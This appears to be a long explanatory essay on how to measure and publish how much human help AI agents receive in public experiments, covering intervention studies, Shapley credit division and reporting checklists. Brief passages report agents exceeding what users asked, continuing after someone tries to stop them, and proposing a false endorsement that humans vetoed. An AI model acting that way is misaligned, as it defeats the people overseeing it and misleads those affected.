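| Short-answer instruction, reading comprehension | +66.2 | +18.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Instructions written in one attempt, research in Wikipedia | −22.8 | −22.0 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| Instructions refined through practice, office procedures | +13.5 | +15.2 | +13.3 | +3.6 |

The 18-word short-answer instruction raised the agent's score by 66 points on the minimal scaffold but made almost no difference on the richer ones, which made the agent give short answers anyway. Without the instruction, the agent on the minimal scaffold tended to answer in full sentences, which the scoring program marked as wrong. The instruction didn't teach the agent any facts. When Jin and colleagues checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response, the agent scored 96.1 on the minimal scaffold without the instruction.

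The instructions for Wikipedia research led the agent to repeat badly formed commands until it ran out of turns. Error reports from the scaffold let it notice and correct the commands. The office-procedure instructions stayed useful alongside error reports because they told the agent to check a condition before making a payment, and a payment that breaks the rules doesn't produce an error message.

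Help developed for one agent can also hurt another. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol instructions developed with Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model. GPT-5.6-sol's score on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. It still found the answer about as often as before, but the instructions led it to fill the answer box with a worksheet. Adding error reports did not help, because a worksheet in the answer box is not technically an error.

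An operator therefore can't test each form of help separately and add up the gains. Jin and colleagues tried to predict the scores of combinations of model, skill and scaffold that they had left out. Adding the three separate effects explained 73% of the variation on average, and allowing each pair to interact raised that to 81%.

Their results also show that an entry in an intervention log such as "Operator pointed out the error, agent fixed it" doesn't mean the run succeeded. On spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3.5-9B fixed about two thirds of the errors that it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct spreadsheet.

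### Telling help from luck

One run with help and one without can differ by chance, as with the Pokémon scaffolds. Jin and colleagues describe how testers could allow for this by running the same set-up repeatedly, finding the difference that 95% of pairs of those runs stay within, and counting only larger improvements. They didn't calculate this threshold for their own results, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

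Rerunning only the failures makes luck look like help. If an agent succeeds half the time and the operators rerun its 40 failures with a useless hint, about 20 will succeed, and the hint will seem to have rescued them. The operators should also rerun the successes with the hint and subtract the new failures, which would be about half of those runs, from the gains.

Even a careful comparison may test more than one thing. The scaffold with error reports also allowed retries, so Jin and colleagues can't say how much of its benefit came from the reports alone. Paired reruns also need a task that can be restarted from the same point, and a shop full of customers can't be.

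### Deciding by coin toss when to help

Operators can avoid rewinding a run by letting chance decide when they intervene. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Whenever an agent reaches a point where someone could help, the software records the situation and tosses a virtual coin to decide whether the agent gets help before it continues. Since the toss doesn't depend on how the run is going, the situations with help and those without are alike on average. This removes the bias that arises when operators step in only at bad moments.

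The effect of one intervention is:

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | history h]

Here h is everything on record up to that point, including the task, the agent's actions, its proposed next step and any earlier help. Y(1) is the final result if the agent gets help now, and Y(0) is the result if it doesn't. E is the average over many runs with that history, used because a single run can't give both results.

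Suppose an agent proposes to cancel an order in 200 similar situations, and coin flips send 100 of the proposals to a reviewer. If 70 of the reviewed runs succeed and 62 of the other 100 do, the estimated effect of review is 8 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small, so the method needs a lot of data.

The effect also depends on whether the agent gets help later. Sawarni and colleagues use two continuation rules. Under one, coin flips continue to determine whether the agent gets help at later points. Under the other, the agent gets no more help. For example, an agent might have made a mistake that will ruin the run unless a reviewer catches it, either now or an hour from now. If there will be no later review, a review now turns failure into success, so b(h) is 1. If the later review depends on a coin flip, the mistake has a 50% chance of being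 caught anyway, so b(h) is only 0.5.

Operators often want to know the value of a standing rule, such as "review every cancellation". Sawarni and colleagues call this the policy gain:

gain = E[Y if operators always follow the rule] − E[Y if they never intervene]

The policy gain generally doesn't equal the sum of the separate effects. In the example, each review alone would be worth 1, but a rule that requires both is also worth 1, because either review is enough to save the run.

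Sawarni and colleagues can estimate the gain without running the agent under the new rule. They take the actual result of each run, add the estimated effect of every review that the rule would have required but the coin flip didn't assign, and subtract the estimated effect of every review that the coin flip assigned but the rule would not have required. Averaging these adjusted results gives the estimated value of the rule. This calculation, like the one for the rule of no further help, relies on a statistical model of how the effect varies with the history, and can be wrong if the model is wrong. The estimate for continuing to assign reviews by coin flip doesn't have this weakness.

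### What reviewing an agent's actions was worth

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. A third model, GPT-6 Luna (unrelated to the shopkeeper), provided the help. Before an agent used a tool, the coin flip determined whether GPT-6 Luna would check the proposed action. GPT-6 Luna could approve the action, replace it or ask the user a question.

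In the retail test, the agents handled orders for simulated customers. From 2,280 runs with GPT-5 nano, Sawarni and colleagues estimated that reviews helped both when the agent looked something up and when it changed something. The evidence was clear for cancelling orders and exchanging items, but not for changing how a customer paid. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing lookups of account details helped, so an operator who saw only the average would have dropped a useful check.

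They also tested nine rules, each covering one kind of action, directly with GPT-5 nano in 456 runs per rule. All nine improved the success rate, both in these tests and in the estimates from the coin-toss data, and the two margins of error overlapped for every rule. One set of 2,280 coin-toss runs gave roughly the same answers as 4,104 runs made specially to test the rules, which is good evidence for the method, at least in this setting.

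ToolSandbox simulates a phone on which the agent sends messages, sets reminders and looks things up, and its score gives partial credit. A review raised GPT-5 nano's score for work with times and calculations by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8), so the true effect could be zero. For one tool in that group, which turns a date and time into a computer timestamp, the estimated gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

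The timestamp result is promising, but it comes from a search through 49 overlapping groups of actions. Even if reviews had no effect, about two or three of 49 such intervals would be expected to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial. They also note that stronger agents may benefit less from reviews.

### Randomising viewers' suggestions

A public experiment could use the same idea to measure what its audience contributes:

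1. A moderator immediately passes on any message that warns of harm to someone, a legal problem or a leak of private information.
2. For every other suggestion, the software saves what the agent is doing and what it plans to do next.
3. The software delivers the suggestion at once or after 24 hours, with equal probability.
4. A coder who can't see the chat records whether the agent got past its current obstacle within two hours.

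The operators should tell viewers in advance that some messages will arrive late. They could instead withhold half of the suggestions permanently, but viewers would probably lose interest sooner. However, a delay only measures the value of getting advice today rather than tomorrow, so advice that is equally useful tomorrow will look worthless.

Suppose agents get past 30% of obstacles within two hours without a suggestion and 45% with one. The operators would need about 160 suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A popular stream might collect that many in a few weeks.

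However, a single long run can't show how the suggestions affected the final result. Sawarni and colleagues had thousands of runs, each with its own outcome, but a month-long fundraiser has only one total. Its operators can only measure short-term results, such as whether the agent fixed its donation page that afternoon, and a suggestion that helps with the page may not bring in any money.

A watching crowd also makes the method's assumptions harder to meet. One is that help in one run doesn't affect another. That assumption fails if each suggestion within a single run counts as a separate test, because an agent that gets a tip on Monday may write it in its notes and use it on Thursday, when it is supposed to be working without help. In AI Village, it may also pass the tip to the other agents.

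Another assumption is that the record shows what help the agent got. If the software holds back a suggestion, another viewer may notice the same problem and post the same advice, or someone may email the agent. Viewers may also try harder to help when they see an agent struggling. The agent that didn't receive the suggestion then gets plenty of other help, so the suggestion appears to be worth less than it was.

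The method also requires that, in every situation it covers, a message could have been either delivered or withheld. Urgent warnings are always delivered, so the experiment can't measure their value, although they may be the most valuable messages.

Operators can reduce some of these problems by randomising whole days. They could open the chat on 20 days chosen at random and close it on 20 others, ignoring the first hour of each day while the previous day's effects fade. AI Village closed and reopened its chat in 2025, but it didn't choose the dates at random. Randomising days leaves only 40 days to compare, so it would detect only large effects. It also can't erase what the agents have already learned.

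### Three ways to divide one result

Even perfect tests would not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose a fundraiser had three contributors: the agent (A), the operators who repair its software during the run (O) and the audience (V). Suppose also that we knew how much money each combination of them would have raised.

| Who takes part | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | $100 |
| Operators alone | $0 |
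| Audience alone | $0 |
| Agent and operators | $300 |
| Agent and audience | $500 |
| Operators and audience | $200 |
| All three | $1,000 |

The fundraiser collected $1,000. The agent would have raised $100 alone, which is one measure of its contribution. Another is how much less the fundraiser would have collected without it. The operators and the audience would have raised $200 without the agent, so by this measure it contributed $800. The same test gives $500 for the operators and $700 for the audience. The three amounts add up to $2,000, twice what the fundraiser collected.

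The Shapley value divides the actual total among the contributors. If they join one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in the total when they join. That credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages each contributor's credit over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as measuring a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

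| Order of joining | Agent | Operators | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, O, V | $100 | $200 | $700 |
| A, V, O | $100 | $500 | $400 |
| O, A, V | $300 | $0 | $700 |
| O, V, A | $800 | $0 | $200 |
| V, A, O | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| V, O, A | $800 | $200 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$433** | **$233** | **$333** |

When the agent joins last, for example, the others have already raised $200, so it gets credit for the remaining $800. The averages add up to $1,000, apart from rounding.

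With more contributors, it is easier to use a formula. For a contributor i in a team of n people or systems, it is:

share of i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the amount group S would raise, |S| is its number of members, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, join before i. For the agent, the sum is 1/3 × $100 + 1/6 × $300 + 1/6 × $500 + 1/3 × $800, or about $433.

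### Why none of these is the true share

Each of the three amounts for the agent is useful for a different decision. A charity with no technical staff and no fans should look at the $100, because that is about what it could expect from the agent. Operators deciding whether to keep the agent in this project should look at the $800. The $433 would be useful for sharing out a prize.

There are good arguments for the Shapley value when the aim is to share something. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that credit by removal fails when several people are involved, because the credit can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so removing either would have made no difference, and neither would get credit. The Shapley value gives each half.

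It also divides the credit for the roughly 480 conjectures that Claude Opus 5 disproved after george told it to switch to mathematics. If neither would have produced any disproofs without the other, each gets credit for about 240. This avoids counting the disproofs twice, but an equal split seems strange when george sent a message and the agent did the mathematics.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors who make the same difference get the same share, and those who never make a difference get nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, is that a contributor's credit for two results together equals the sum of their credit for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, show that the Shapley value remains the only such rule even when a contributor could have reached the result in another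 way. They consider additivity the hardest condition to defend.

They also prove that dividing credit in a way that meets these conditions can reward bad choices. Suppose the agent's developer wants to maximize the agent's Shapley share and can choose between the fundraiser above and one that the agent runs alone, which would raise $500. The agent's share is $433 in the first and $500 in the second, so the developer would choose the second, and the charity would get half as much money.

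Rules that aren't additive can avoid this flaw. One example, from Doron-Arad and Mossel, splits credit equally among everyone who could have made a difference under any of the available options. The agent would then get $333 from the shared fundraiser and $167 from its solo one, so its developer would prefer the shared one, which raises more. But an equal split ignores how much each contributor did. Credit by removal would also favour the shared fundraiser here, though Sempere gives examples in which it leads people to choose the worse project.

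The shares also depend on how one groups the contributors. Suppose the operators are two engineers whose repairs work only if both take part. Counting each engineer as a separate contributor raises the operators' combined share from $233 to $317 and lowers the agent's from $433 to $392, even though nothing about the fundraiser has changed. One could just as well split the audience into individual donors, or the agent into its model and its scaffold.

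### Why the values are rarely known

A real fundraiser reveals only the last line of the first table, the amount all three raised together. The other six amounts are for fundraisers that never took place. Each combination would also have to be run several times, because donations vary so much by chance. Ten four-week fundraisers for each of the seven combinations would take more than five years if they ran one after another, and by then both the model and the audience would have changed.

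The number of combinations doubles with every contributor, so ten contributors would need 1,023 amounts, one for each combination. *Who Deserves the Reward?*, a 2026 paper on training teams of AI agents, calls estimating every agent's credit computationally intractable. Its approximation is to remove one agent's part from a completed run and measure how far the score falls. This is credit by removal, so the shares may again fail to add up to the total.

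Some of the combinations are also unclear. An agent "alone" still needs a computer, an account and someone to pay the bills, so the $100 applies only if the operators set everything up and then left. Without the agent, its fans might have given the same money to another charity. Those gifts count only if the aim is to help charities in general rather than one in particular.

Operators can still make rough estimates and show how much the agent's share depends on them. The amount the operators and audience would have raised without the agent is especially hard to guess. If it could be anywhere from $0 to $600 and the other amounts stay the same, the agent's Shapley share ranges from $500 down to $300, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting only $433.

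## What to publish so that outsiders can check a success claim

Operators should publish their records, because without them outsiders can't estimate even a range for an agent's share of a result. Few people will read months of logs, so operators should also publish a one-page report that links each line to the part of the log that supports it.

### The ten fields

| Field | False impression it prevents | How operators could game it |
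|---|---|---|
| Claim and success measure, dated before the start | The agent hit a target that the operators in fact chose after seeing the result | Register several claims and publicise the one that came true |
| Starting conditions: model, memory, money, tools, accounts, followers | The agent built things that it started with | List an account but not its thousands of followers |
| Number of runs and restarts | A lucky attempt was typical | Call the failed attempts "pilots" |
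| Interventions, by strength | The agent got itself out of trouble | Relabel interventions as maintenance |
| Scaffold versions, with dates and authors | One version of the software did all the work | Hide a major repair among trivial edits |
| Suggestions made and acted on | Every idea was the agent's own | Count chat messages but not emails |
| Results by route | The agent's work brought in every gift or sale | File friends' gifts under "unknown" |
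| Costs, including operator labour | The project paid for itself | Pay some bills from another account |
| Longest stretch without human input | The agent never worked alone, or always did | Count hours when the agent was idle |
| Decisions that humans vetoed | The agent's judgement was as good as its published actions | Warn the agent off informally, so that it never asks |

Relabelling is probably the easiest of these tricks. An operator could close a frozen tab, sign the agent in to its donation account, leave the right page open, and log all of this as "browser maintenance". The agent would then continue as if it had solved the problem itself. To prevent this, operators should classify each act by its effect on the agent, whatever their reason for it. By this rule, restarting Gemini's misclicking computer in AI Village was an intervention.

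Readers can also check the fields against each other. An operator who reports two short interventions but 60 hours of labour needs to explain the rest of the time.

### A specimen report

In this invented example, an agent raises money for a food bank.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and success measure | Posted two days before the first run: "Within 20 working days, new donors who follow a link in the agent's own messages will give at least $400." Result: $410, target met |
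| Starting conditions | One named model with an empty memory. The operators supplied an email account, a donation page and a social media account with 400 followers |
| Runs and restarts | Three runs, each with an empty memory. The operators stopped run 1 on day 4 because the agent kept writing to invalid addresses; it had raised $40. A power cut, a fault on the list agreed in advance, ended run 2 before any gifts arrived. Run 3 lasted 20 days at 6 hours a day. The entries below describe run 3 |
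| Interventions | 8: three reminders, one leading question, two instructions, two CAPTCHAs solved for the agent |
| Scaffold versions | 1.0 on days 1–5; 1.1 on days 6–10 (rejects invalid addresses); 1.2 on days 11–20 (allows longer notes). The operators wrote both changes. Gifts from the agent's outreach: $0, $90 and $320 |
| Suggestions | 60 made, 41 read, 12 acted on, 3 traceable in the result |
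| Results by route | Viewers: $620 from 14 gifts. Organisers' contacts: $300 from 3. Agent's outreach: $410 from 9, the smallest of them $15. Unknown: $130 from 5. Total: $1,460 from 31 |
| Costs | Model use $780, hosting $90, operator labour $840 (14 hours at $60). Total: $1,710. Runs 1 and 2 cost another $290 |
| Longest stretch without human input | 7 running hours, in which the agent took 310 actions. Median stretch: 50 minutes |
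| Vetoes | 26 requests for approval: 21 approved, 2 changed, 3 refused (a mass email to 200 journalists, a $300 advertisement, and a false statement that the food bank had endorsed the agent) |

The strongest claim this report supports is "In the second of two counted attempts, an agent met a target set in advance by raising $410 from nine new donors in 120 hours, with two software repairs and human review of some of its decisions."

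The report doesn't support the headline "AI agent raises $1,460 for charity by itself", because viewers and the organisers' contacts gave $920 (63%) of the money. The project also cost $250 more than it raised, even without counting the earlier runs. The report doesn't show that the agent would succeed again either, since it passed by only $10 and would have failed if any one of the nine gifts had been missing.

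The agent's longest stretch without human input, seven hours, is close to what chance would produce. People gave the agent 96 inputs in 120 hours (60 suggestions, 26 approval decisions, 8 interventions and 2 scaffold changes), or one every 75 minutes on average. If n inputs arrive at random, the longest gap between them will be roughly the average gap multiplied by (ln n + 0.58), which here is about 6.4 hours. Even an agent that gets frequent help will therefore have one long stretch alone, so operators should report the median stretch as well as the longest.

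The three vetoes are hard to interpret from a count without details. Refusing the mass email may have lost the food bank some gifts, while refusing the false endorsement may have saved the whole project from a scandal.

### What existing checklists would add

Medical researchers have a similar form, the DECIDE-AI checklist, for studies in which clinicians first use an AI adviser with real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The checklist came out of a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries.

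DECIDE-AI is useful here because it allows for changes to a system during a study. Vasey and colleagues want researchers to account for version updates and analyse how performance changes with them, so the specimen gives the money raised under each scaffold version. They also mention analysing learning curves. Operators of a public experiment may learn which reminders work, and the agent will then seem to improve when only its helpers have. A report could show this by giving the interventions for each week.

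DECIDE-AI does not cover costs. The experts gave two proposed items on health economics a median score of 6 out of 9, and many called economics a separate kind of evaluation, so the organisers dropped both items. Leaving out costs may be reasonable for a first clinical study, but it would not work for an agent whose operators say it made a profit.

A standard list of items also lets outsiders grade reports. For example, *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scores studies of AI for this eye disease by how closely they follow DECIDE-AI.

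The Agents4Science conference of October 2025, which accepted only papers with an AI as the main author, had authors fill in a form estimating the AI's share of four stages of work: forming the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four categories, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

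A fundraiser could report who did what at each stage: planning, building web pages, contacting people and reporting. Readers could then see whether people had shaped the plan and left the agent to carry it out. At the conference, humans contributed more to the early stages than to the analysis and writing.

The percentages are weak evidence. Authors had no common way to measure 95% of a hypothesis, and they had a reason to overstate the AI's share because the conference was for AI-led papers. Bianchi and colleagues report that 23.3% of submissions were at least 95% AI in every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers, and suggest that better work involved more human help. But 14.9% is only about seven papers, and if the organisers had accepted papers at random, they would have accepted seven or fewer of these about one time in ten.

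Mathematicians at Google DeepMind and several universities propose a record that follows the order of events. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, call it a "human-AI interaction card". It lists what the humans asked, what the AI answered and what the humans did next, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. One of their cards describes a paper on graphs:

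1. The human authors asked Gemini 3 Deep Think to prove an inequality, and it gave a fully correct proof.
2. They asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, supplied an outline with the crucial ideas.
3. The humans worked out the details and devised new, simpler proofs.

This is more informative than a percentage, because readers can see that the AI supplied the strategy and people made it rigorous. A public experiment could publish a card like this for each main result, such as the opening of a shop.

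The cards also show what Feng, Trinh and colleagues mean by "without any human intervention", a phrase they use for a paper on structure constants in geometry. The paper's card lists three human questions, each followed by a fully correct answer. People chose the problem and wrote the final paper, but Aletheia produced the mathematics. By contrast, Kang and colleagues write that their agent composed a data-selection policy "without human design input", although the scaffold that people built required it to cite and adapt an earlier method at every step. A card for this work would have to list that requirement.

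Cards work less well when the collaboration is messy. One of the three published cards reduces the work on a generalised problem to five entries. But elsewhere in the paper the team describes the same interaction as too messy to replicate exactly, and a month in AI Village would be far messier.

A card for one success also leaves out the failures around it, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues report separately. They gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that experts could mark right or wrong, 13 correctly answered the intended question. For four of those, Aletheia was apparently the first to solve all or part of the problem.

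Even one extra attempt can raise a success count. Google DeepMind reported solving six of the ten FirstProof research problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two runs solved it. The runs used different base models, and one solved four problems while the other solved five. The team published both sets of results, so readers can see how much the second attempt helped.

The newest of these forms, the checklist in *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026), covers any research done with AI agents. It has 17 core items and five optional ones, including a record of where the humans agreed or disagreed with the agent's decisions. Disagreements that changed nothing would be useful to add to the list of vetoes, because they show that somebody was paying attention. The completed form is also machine-readable, so researchers could compare hundreds of runs.

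In ACORN, the agent drafts the form from its conversation history and a human corrects it. This saves time but is risky in a public experiment because agents' recollections are unreliable. At Agents4Science, an automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of submissions. Operators should have software count the interventions in the log and let the agent draft only the descriptions.

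### What incident databases omit

When an agent causes harm, outsiders may find a summary in a public incident database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures in 695 incidents from the two main databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, into 12 types, such as an agent doing more than the user asked or continuing after someone tries to stop it. All 12 types occurred both when a user was involved at every step and when the agent worked more independently.

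They found that neither database records:

- how autonomously the agent was running;
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm;
- whether it had to stop for approval at any point;
- whether anyone could undo the result;
- who bore the harm.

The number of actions since the last human input is especially useful to publish. An agent that deletes a file one step after an instruction may have misunderstood the instruction, but if the deletion comes 400 steps later, the operators should also ask why nobody was watching.

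In the newsroom trial of Project Vend, two versions of a vending agent were tried in turn, and both failed under deliberate attack. Wang and colleagues, relying on a database entry, instead describe one agent that gradually drifted from its profit goal over three weeks as customers talked it into giving things away. An entry that included the model versions and the customers' messages would have prevented this misreading.

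An agent's absence from an incident database is not evidence that it behaved well. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two databases, 20 from one and 16 from the other, and found only six in both.

### What outsiders can do when logs are missing

Outsiders can start with records that the operators don't control. Donation platforms have totals, public files have earlier versions, and people who received an agent's emails can report what was in them and when they arrived. Staff and customers can describe what happened in a shop. Outsiders can also ask the operators narrow questions, such as "How many of the agent's emails did you refuse last week?" If the operators don't answer, outsiders should write "unknown" rather than zero.

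A claim should also give a wider range when records are missing. If the food bank's operators had published only their total, the agent's outreach could have brought in anything from nothing to $1,460. Because the sources of all but five gifts are known, the range is $410 to $540.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) looks for human control in the timing of agents' actions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days of the site's launch in January 2026, agents appeared to be founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. Humans could easily have been behind these posts, because security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let people post as any agent.

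Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals and that a human telling it to post would disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.44. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

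The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 55,932 accounts, 82% had posted fewer than five times, too few to be classified. Among the other 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between.

The main problem is that an agent can post irregularly without human help. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several causes: another account mentions the agent, the site limits how often it can post, its owner's laptop shuts down, or it wakes up and decides not to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous even if nobody intervenes.

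A single long interruption has a larger effect. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study. If the calculation included that gap, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the two weeks would have a CoV of about 1.1 and count as human-influenced.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives evidence that accounts with irregular timing can be automated. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of its data, 99 had irregular timing, but most acted far too fast for a person. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. The study counted comments as well as posts and used a cut-off of 0.7, so its results don't directly show errors in Li's classification.

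Li had no accounts whose human involvement was known, so the main check on the classification was the shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. In one passage, Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first and were 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, Li reports that the regular agents resumed before their human operators did. These claims can't both be right, and a regular agent also needed a human to log it in again. The wording of posts and the profiles of the accounts' owners showed no significant link with timing, so they don't support the classification either.

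Li's best-known conclusion is that none of six viral themes, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the accounts that started them. Since 15.3% of accounts had regular timing, four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Humans may well have started the religion, but the posting times add little evidence for it.

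Regular timing is stronger evidence, because few people would post on the hour, day and night, for a week. It shows that software triggered the posts, but not who chose their content. An owner could write "found a religion" in the agent's instructions and leave it to post every four hours.

Timing is more useful for showing that several accounts work together. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of the comments in one part of the data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This strongly suggests that the accounts were coordinated, though not necessarily by one person.

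### Privacy, volume and selective release

Full logs would make most of this investigation unnecessary, but they contain information about people who didn't agree to have it published. A fundraiser's log may include donors' names and private emails, and a shop's log may show why an employee was late. Removing the employee's name doesn't help much if the shop has only three employees, since anyone who knows them can guess who it was. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek's checklist includes data protection and makes links to anonymised transcripts optional.

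Operators can publish the counts, keep personal messages private, and let an independent reader check the counts against the messages. They should mark each deletion in the log with a reason, such as "donor's address". Otherwise readers can't tell whether text was removed to protect a donor or to hide an instruction to the agent. Viewers and staff should know before the run starts what the operators will publish.

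Logs can also be too long for outsiders to read. At ten seconds each, AI Village's 1.14 million computer turns would take more than 3,000 hours to read, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Operators may also publish everything and count on nobody finding the important part, so a log needs an index of interventions, vetoes and scaffold changes.

Outsiders can check that index by examining a random sample of hours. Suppose the operators left out an intervention in each of 12 of the food bank agent's 120 running hours. An outsider who examined 20 hours chosen at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those 12. The outsider has to choose the hours after the operators hand over the index, because operators who knew the sample in advance could correct only the entries for those hours.

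Operators could still alter the raw log before anyone samples it. To guard against this, they can publish a daily hash, a short code calculated from the log's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Kang and colleagues' benchmark similarly saves each of the agent's attempts, with its results and notes, under a hash. A hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published, so it won't reveal any help an operator gave that the software didn't record.

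Operators can mislead readers with accurate logs by publishing only their best run, or only the week in which the agent made a clever sale. They may also have an incentive to overstate what the agent did. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observe that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating how much AI contributed to their own papers. Operators should commit before the first run to publishing the same fields for every run, including those they abandon. Operators who do this may look worse than competitors who publish nothing, unless readers treat the competitors' blank fields as unknown.
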